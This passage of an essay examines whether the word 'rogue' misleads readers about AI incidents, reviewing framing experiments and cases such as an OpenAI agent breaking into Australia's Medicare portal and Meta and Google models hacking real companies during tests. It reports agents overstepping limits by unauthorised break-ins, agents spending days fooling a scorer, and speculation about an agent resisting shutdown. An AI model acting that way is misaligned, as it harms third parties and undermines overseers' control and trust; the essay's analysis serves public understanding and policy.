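| 2015: five policies, both teams' data, recoded | 34% | 30% |
| 2015: two policies | 61% | 53% |

A small effect is therefore still plausible, but a large one isn't. In 2011 the researchers stressed that the metaphor made more difference to people's answers than party loyalty did. By 2015 they estimated its effect at 5 to 7 percentage points, while Republicans were 10 to 20 points more likely than others to choose enforcement.

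The effect might be larger for AI. Steen and colleagues mention a theory that metaphors influence only people who need them to understand the subject, and most people already have some idea of what crime is. AI is less familiar. The methods supplement to the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports that the American public did not have a good grasp of what AI is or how it works.

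### A tool or an artist?

In 2018 Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait made with AI, for $432,500. Christie's described it as the creation of an algorithm, although a French art collective had selected and printed it, using software that other people had largely written. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) gave about 320 people a story based on this case. One version presented the AI as a tool that a human artist used, and the other as an artist in its own right.

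People who read about an AI artist gave the human artist less responsibility, but gave more to both the AI and the technologist who had created the learning algorithm. These differences were modest, at roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. People followed the same pattern when they divided $400,000 of prize money or fines among the humans. The wording had much the same effect whether the picture sold at auction or led to a fine for breaching copyright.

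This result complicates the objection that "rogue" excuses companies. Treating the AI as an agent moved some responsibility from the user to the maker, rather than reducing it for both. In the AISI case, AISI was the user and Anthropic the maker, so a similar shift would have put more of the blame on Anthropic. OpenAI was both user and maker when its agents broke into Hugging Face, and we can't tell from this experiment whether its total share of the blame would have risen or fallen. The two versions also differed in their whole description of the AI, so the result doesn't show the effect of a single word.

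### "How they think"

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks, repeats the warning that people may blame a system they see as autonomous instead of the humans behind it. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested the effects of anthropomorphic language on 815 Americans. Most read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems, in one of two versions. One version referred to how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other to "the mechanisms behind them".

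Before and after reading, people ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for various harms. They also answered questions about jobs, safety testing, losing control of AI and AI's effect on society. When the researchers pooled the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured little or no effect of wording on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other.

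Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, they had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. So a single reading session can change some opinions, and the articles' content apparently mattered more than how human they made AI sound.

Still, the experiment is weaker evidence about blame than about the other opinions. Even the alarming articles did not change how much responsibility people gave to users or developers, so we don't know whether anything people read in one session could have changed those rankings. For language models alone, the results on the AI's responsibility and on loss of control were inconclusive. The main texts were also neutral explanations that described no accident, whereas "rogue" both makes software sound like a person and implies that it did something wrong.

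### Blame without a label

In an experiment from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about a user who told an AI to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They blamed the AI more than the user and judged that it had caused more of the harm. Everyone read the same story, so the experiment didn't test the effect of wording. But it suggests that people can blame an AI for an unsanctioned action even when nobody has called it rogue, which leaves less blame for the label to add.

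The story had only two characters, and neither was the company that built the AI. Blame can depend on whom people can choose to blame, so *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) compares how mock jurors divide fault when the AI is one of the options and after the researchers remove it. It also distinguishes blame from payment, citing a survey in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more.

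### Three different effects

Suppose three people read that an agent "went rogue" in AISI's test. The first concludes, wrongly, that it escaped from a sealed computer. The second knows that AISI had given it internet access but blames the agent anyway. The third blames AISI and now wants a ban on such agents. The word "rogue" may have affected what the first reader thinks happened, whom the second blames and whether the third supports a ban. Each of these effects can occur without the others.

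The crime experiments measured which remedies people favoured, and Epstein and colleagues measured how people assigned responsibility and money. Hou and colleagues measured general opinions and judgements of responsibility, but not support for any particular law or fix. None of these studies tested whether the wording gave readers a false belief about what had happened in a particular incident, which is the main worry about "rogue" because the word can suggest a disobedient employee or a hostile government.

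### Would experts react the same way?

The report on Addison was a few sentences long and did not explain why crime had risen, so readers had to guess. A reader of AISI's full account can find out what the prompt said, which filters were off and what each agent did, and has much less need to guess from a label. Experts may also already have firm opinions, but these don't necessarily protect them from framing. Steen and colleagues review conflicting findings on whether it works best on people who know little about a subject or on people who know something.

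Results from the public may not apply to specialists. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI researchers and members of the public imagined working at a technology company and coming to believe that its largest AI model had subjective experience. The two groups' ratings of their support for the project differed significantly.

But experts seldom read everything. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in needed a language model to get through the agents' records, and a security team may start with only an alert. The most relevant result at that stage is which aspect of Addison people chose to investigate. An engineer who hears that an agent has gone rogue might search its reasoning for a motive before checking whether somebody left an internet connection open. Legislators, who may read only a headline and a short briefing, resemble the people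 in these experiments more than experts do.

### How to test "rogue"

A direct test could describe a furniture shop whose AI agent deletes the customer database while trying to cut the storage bill, when the owner never said anything about the database. Participants would all read the same facts under one of four opening sentences: the agent "went rogue and deleted" the database, "took an unsanctioned action and deleted" it, "malfunctioned and deleted" it, or simply "deleted" it. The last wording would be a useful comparison but not a neutral one. Thibodeau and Boroditsky found that people thought "Crime is a problem" made crime sound less serious than either metaphor did, and "deleted" alone might also make the agent's action sound less serious.

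Some participants should read the opening sentence at the end instead, and others should read a full incident report. The participants should include people who investigate such incidents for a living.

| Effect | What to ask | What would show that "rogue" matters |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Had the owner forbidden the agent to delete the database? Had it behaved differently before? | More people "remember" a ban that did not exist, or a change the report never mentioned |
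| Blame | Divide 100 points among the agent, its maker and the shop; then divide them again without the agent | The agent gets more points, or the split between maker and shop changes |
| Remedy | Choose between replacing the agent, restricting its access and fining its maker | People choose a different remedy |

Before starting, the researchers should ask a separate group what each remedy is meant to achieve and settle how to code the remedies, to avoid another dispute like the one about neighbourhood watch. They would also need about 1,560 people for each wording, six times as many as in each group of the two-policy crime experiment. That would give them an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in the share of readers who choose a given remedy, if half would normally choose it.

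## What the pictures share, where they conflict, and the errors that follow

Nobody has yet measured how strongly the word "rogue" sways readers, but it is easier to see what the word can lead them to assume. Rogue traders, rogue states and the two kinds of rogue program give four different pictures:

| Question | Trader | State | Runaway process | Malicious program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose rule was broken? | The employer's, and often the criminal law | A treaty, a UN resolution or a stronger country's demands | Perhaps nobody's | The computer owner's, and usually the criminal law |
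| Was the offender inside or outside the body that made the rule? | Inside | Outside | Inside, if there is an offender at all | Usually outside |
| Whose purpose did the act serve? | The trader's, and the employer's if the bet pays off | The state's own | Nobody's | That of whoever wrote or sent the program |
| Who applied the label, and when? | The employer, after a loss | A rival government, when politics allows | The operator, when something visibly goes wrong | The victim or an expert, on finding the program |
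| What remedy follows? | Dismiss, prosecute, tighten controls | Contain, deter, bargain or fight | Stop it, correct the fault, add limits | Remove it, close the way in, find the sender |

In each picture, somebody claims the right to set an order and usually also applies the label "rogue" to whatever departs from it. A bank sets limits for its traders, an administrator decides what may run on her network, and Washington claimed to speak for the "family of nations". These claims aren't equally good, as the American complaints against North Korea and Cuba showed. Anyone who repeats the label accepts the claim behind it, often without asking who made it.

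The pictures have little else in common. Investigators could learn something by looking for Nick Leeson's motive, but Knight Capital's old code had no motive. People can also combine parts of different pictures into a case that fits none of them. If they take "insider" from the trader and "enemy" from the state, for example, they get a traitor, which is not what investigators found at Hugging Face.

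### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with figures on Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without an account or password. It read internal files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or kept a way back in.

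Nobody had asked this agent to attack anything. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the agent was at first denied some of the information it sought. That denial gave it some warning that it was going too far. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, said it had "scaled the fence".

It is less clear whether the agent broke one of OpenAI's rules. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that its models had accessed government sites "in ways they were not directed to", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). An employer who sends a researcher to look up some figures may not think to forbid climbing through a window, though most people would think that limit obvious. We can't tell from Kwon's statement whether OpenAI had stated such a limit.

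The legal position is also unsettled. According to a news report reproduced in HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the agent broke no current law. But the report also explains that the police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, which doesn't settle whether there was one. In September, Marles had said that the breach raised questions about whether somebody had broken the law.

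In November, the Australian prime minister's office described "a rogue AI agent" that "had infiltrated government websites", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. The two descriptions are compatible, since Australia was objecting to the intrusion into its websites and OpenAI was describing a departure from its own plans. But "infiltrated" also suggests a spy working against the government, whereas the agent was looking for statistics.

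### Meta's and Google's models

Irregular, which provided the environments for Anthropic's security tests, also tested models for Meta and Google. On 5 August, Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark model had broken into another company's systems after Irregular mistakenly gave it internet access. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that the model had also made changes inside those systems. Irregular called the incident the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, and said that the model had not escaped from a sandbox.

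Google's case happened in May but became public only in September. Irregular had asked Gemini to retrieve information from a fictional business that shared its name with a real one. Gemini guessed a password and got into the real company's service. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* describes two other cases, in which the model found login details in public repositories and used them. Google said that the model had treated the sites as part of the test and had stopped each time.

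Accounts differ on why Gemini stopped. TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test* cites reports that it recognised the organisations as real. Complex's *Google's Gemini AI Reportedly Hacked Three Companies During Security Tests* reports that it stopped once it had confirmed that it had access. Stopping because the organisations were real would show some restraint, but stopping because it had confirmed access would mean only that it had finished.

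| Question | Medicare portal | Meta's Muse Spark | Google's Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose rule was broken? | The Australian government's; perhaps OpenAI's too | The other company's | The three companies' |
| Was the offender inside or outside the body that made the rule? | Outside the government, inside OpenAI | Outside the company, inside Meta's test | Outside the companies, inside Google's test |
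| Whose purpose did the act serve? | OpenAI's research question | The task in a hacking test | The task in a hacking test |
| Who applied the label, and when? | The press in September, then the government | The press, on the day Meta confirmed it | The press, about four months later |
| What remedy followed? | Repairs to the portal; plans for a regulator and compulsory reporting | Irregular corrected its tests; Meta began an investigation | Irregular corrected its tests; the companies were told |

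Meta and Google wanted their models to break into a computer, but the models chose the wrong one. In the Medicare case, OpenAI wanted some figures, and the agent decided on its own to break in to get them. The Medicare agent is closer to a rogue trader than the other two are, because it used a forbidden method to do legitimate work. The Meta and Google incidents began with a mistake in setting up a system, as Knight Capital's did, although Knight's Power Peg software did not guess passwords.

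### From a broken limit to a hostile power

Complex's article opens with the claim that Gemini "took on a life of its own". It then describes a test that required the model to break into something, in which the model guessed a password, used some login details and stopped. Newport thought that in the summer of 2026 many people similarly took the break-ins as evidence that AI systems had begun to follow their own agendas.

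An agent can go past a limit without being an enemy. Leeson went much further past his limits than Gemini did, and he wanted Barings to make money. To conclude that an agent is a hostile power, we would also have to show that it has an aim opposed to ours, that it keeps this aim when its task changes, and that it could keep pursuing it after its owners tried to stop it. Nothing the Medicare agent did supports any of these claims. It was looking for spending figures because OpenAI had asked for them, and it didn't try to keep a way back into the server, as a spy would have.

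A better argument for concern applies even if the agent isn't hostile. An agent that will break into a server to finish a piece of research might also resist a shutdown, because it can't finish once it is off. This is close to Yoshua Bengio's worry about the smaller goals that a system works out for itself. The argument still assumes that the agent would treat a shutdown as another obstacle and could prevent one. Researchers can test both assumptions without deciding whether the agent is hostile.

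### From "only a malfunction" to no serious danger

Google did not think it needed to announce Gemini's break-ins. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google's reasons were that the model had not acted against its training and that the safety checks had worked as intended. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, attributed the incident to human error. Neither article argued that human error is harmless, but readers could easily conclude that a badly configured test is little cause for concern.

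Power Peg had no purpose, and it cost Knight more than $460 million. The tests at Irregular are an even better counterexample, because the same fault led to different results with different models. Gemini happened to stop, so the companies in Google's case were unharmed, though the fault would have allowed much worse. Meta's model reportedly altered another company's systems, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped package that ran on 15 real systems.

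Calling an incident "only a malfunction" would be reassuring if we also knew that the damage would stay small or that somebody would notice in time. Nobody could have counted on timely detection in the case of the Medicare portal. OpenAI took almost two months to find the breach, and Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed Australia might never have discovered it without the company's email. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, called the direct implications minor but said "that doesn't mean that it wasn't a serious issue", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

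### From a deviant agent to an innocent operator

Ahmed and other critics expect AI companies to benefit from this inference, but it is hard to find a company that has drawn it openly. OpenAI apologised to Australia. Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", which shifts responsibility to a contractor, not the model. Kwon came a little closer when he advised Australian organisations to spend more on protecting their websites, though he apologised first. The plainest published example is still President Trump's 2018 remark about "rogue killers", which implied that the Saudi government had not ordered Jamal Khashoggi's death.

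American state attorneys general have drawn the opposite conclusion, writing in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had "unleashed" an experimental model "without reasonable controls or oversight". The National (2026) reported that Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, compared OpenAI's statement to a chemical company's announcement about a "particularly potent version of its product". A company that makes an unusually strong acid needs a stronger container for it and can't use the acid's strength as an excuse.

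The agent's misconduct would clear its operator only if the operator had taken reasonable care and had no duty beyond that. Australia is considering an offence based on the first condition. A company would commit it if a model it had developed did harm and the company had failed to take "reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Under such a law, a rogue agent's misconduct would be a reason to investigate the company. The second condition often fails too, since a careful employer may still have to pay for what an employee does on the job.

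People also make the reverse mistake of blaming the operator and assuming nothing is wrong with the agent. Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that the systems were real, whereas Anthropic's internal research model stopped. Repairing the test environment would protect the next company whose name matches a fictional one, but it would not change Opus 4.7.

### From one picture's remedy to another picture's case

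A threat works only on someone who can foresee the punishment and wants to avoid it. People could argue about whether threats would deter Saddam Hussein, but no threat could have deterred Power Peg, which had no preferences and could not have understood one.

AI agents are harder to classify. The ones that attacked Hugging Face expected a scorer to disqualify cheats, so they spent days trying to fool it. Whatever was going on inside them, they responded to a possible penalty much as Leeson did to the prospect of losing his job. A penalty will therefore deter an agent only if the agent finds obeying the rule easier than hiding the breach.

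Australia's planned penalties mostly avoid this problem because they would fall on companies, which can foresee a fine. But the fines may not be enough to deter them. The AI researcher Toby Walsh said AI companies are so wealthy that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough", and he wants the people in charge to be criminally liable.

The best published example of a borrowed remedy comes from OpenAI. It rebuilt an internal service that its agents had been misusing, which was in effect restarting a runaway process. A restart is enough only if it also removes the cause, and the agents soon made a new message board.

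Shutting down an AI agent also differs from sacking a trader. When Société Générale sacked Jérôme Kerviel, it got rid of the only person with his particular habits. If a company shuts down a misbehaving agent, it can start many more from the same model, and they will probably have the same habits. The closest equivalent to sacking a trader would be to retrain the model or withdraw it.

### How many rogue incidents?

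Gold's report for CNN begins by adding Meta "to the list of companies with AI agents going rogue". If a newspaper counted the incidents on that list, it might count the break-ins by Claude, Gemini and Muse Spark during Irregular's tests as three, one for each company's model. It might instead count seven, because Claude and Gemini each broke into three organisations and Muse Spark into one, or just one, because Irregular attributes them all to the same fault. The Hugging Face attack, which involved about 700 agents, would probably also count as one.

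The total would also mix different kinds of failure. The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* reports that configuration errors had put Meta's and Anthropic's models on the internet, while OpenAI's agent got there by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. That difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know whether companies can keep their models contained.

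Another weakness of counting victims is that the total depends on how hard a company looks for them, and a company that never looked would count none. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. That would give it a far higher count than any other company, but it was also spending more than $500,000 a day on searching its old records.

The companies' own categories don't solve the problem. In another incident, OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a disused German-language wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that OpenAI treated this as misalignment but handled the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident. Google reportedly did not class Gemini's break-ins as misalignment either, because the model had stopped. A list of misalignment incidents based on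 these decisions would include the wiki posts but leave out AI models' break-ins at four companies. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* quotes OpenAI as saying that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment.

A more useful record would have a column for each of the five questions, or separate scores like METR's for overreach and deception. Readers could then count whichever incidents they cared about.

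### The case for keeping the word

CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* says companies will have to report at once "when their AI models go rogue". In the same article, Albanese speaks of "misaligned behaviour or cyber incidents". His wording is more precise, and it would cover Gemini's break-ins even if Google denied that the model was misaligned. But almost anyone can understand CNA's wording, including people who have never heard of misalignment and will vote on the government's response.

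"Rogue" also lets an injured party complain before anybody knows the cause or what the operator intended. A hospital that finds an unknown agent in its records has to cut off the agent's access straight away, whether a thief sent it, a test went wrong or a doctor gave it the wrong password. Albanese had a similar need, because he could not know what OpenAI had told its agent but did know that it had got into a government server without permission.

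Bland language causes its own problems. When OpenAI finally wrote to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, it reported a "security vulnerability" and sent the email to an inbox for tips from the public. Nobody noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Staff then spent days checking whether the vulnerability existed, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. The choice of inbox probably caused most of the delay, but "vulnerability" was also too mild a word, because it means a weakness that somebody might exploit, and an agent had already exploited this one.

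That is a good argument for plain speech but only a moderate one for "rogue". "Our agent broke into your server" would have been just as alarming, and it would have made clear whose agent it was. The word is also less neutral about causes than its defenders need it to be, because an agent that "went rogue" sounds like one that used to behave. Still, keeping the word may do little harm, since the experiments on comparable wording found mostly modest effects or none.

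### What the substitutes lose

"Unsanctioned action", the phrase closest to AISI's, focuses on a particular act and implies nothing about motives or hidden aims. It is a good term for an investigator, but it doesn't indicate how serious the act was, since it covers both an agent that opens a file without permission and one that publishes malware. It also suits a series of acts badly, because a list of separate actions would not convey what hundreds of agents did by cooperating for days.

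Its larger weakness is that it judges every act by whether the operator permitted it. If OpenAI had told its agent to break into the Medicare server, the break-in would have been authorized, and Australia would have had a much more serious grievance.

"Misaligned agent" describes the system behind the act, which is useful if the fault is likely to recur. But someone has to diagnose the fault first, and a hijacked or misinformed agent may have nothing wrong with its aims. People also use the term in two senses. Citizen Digital's report explains misalignment as unintended behaviour, and in that sense Gemini was misaligned, since Google didn't intend it to enter real companies. Google evidently meant only a fault in the model itself. If a company can choose between the two senses after an incident, the term is as convenient for it as "rogue".

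"Unauthorised access" avoids both problems in the Medicare, Meta and Google cases. It describes what happened to the victim, who can confirm it. But it would not cover an agent that deletes its own user's database, and it may not cover the wiki, where the agents' offence was posting an enormous amount of material.

A sentence describes a single incident better than any of these labels. "An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Medicare server" identifies the operator, the task and the victim without implying a motive. People will still need a short name for such incidents as a group, because a sentence like that can't serve as the title of a law or the heading of a list.
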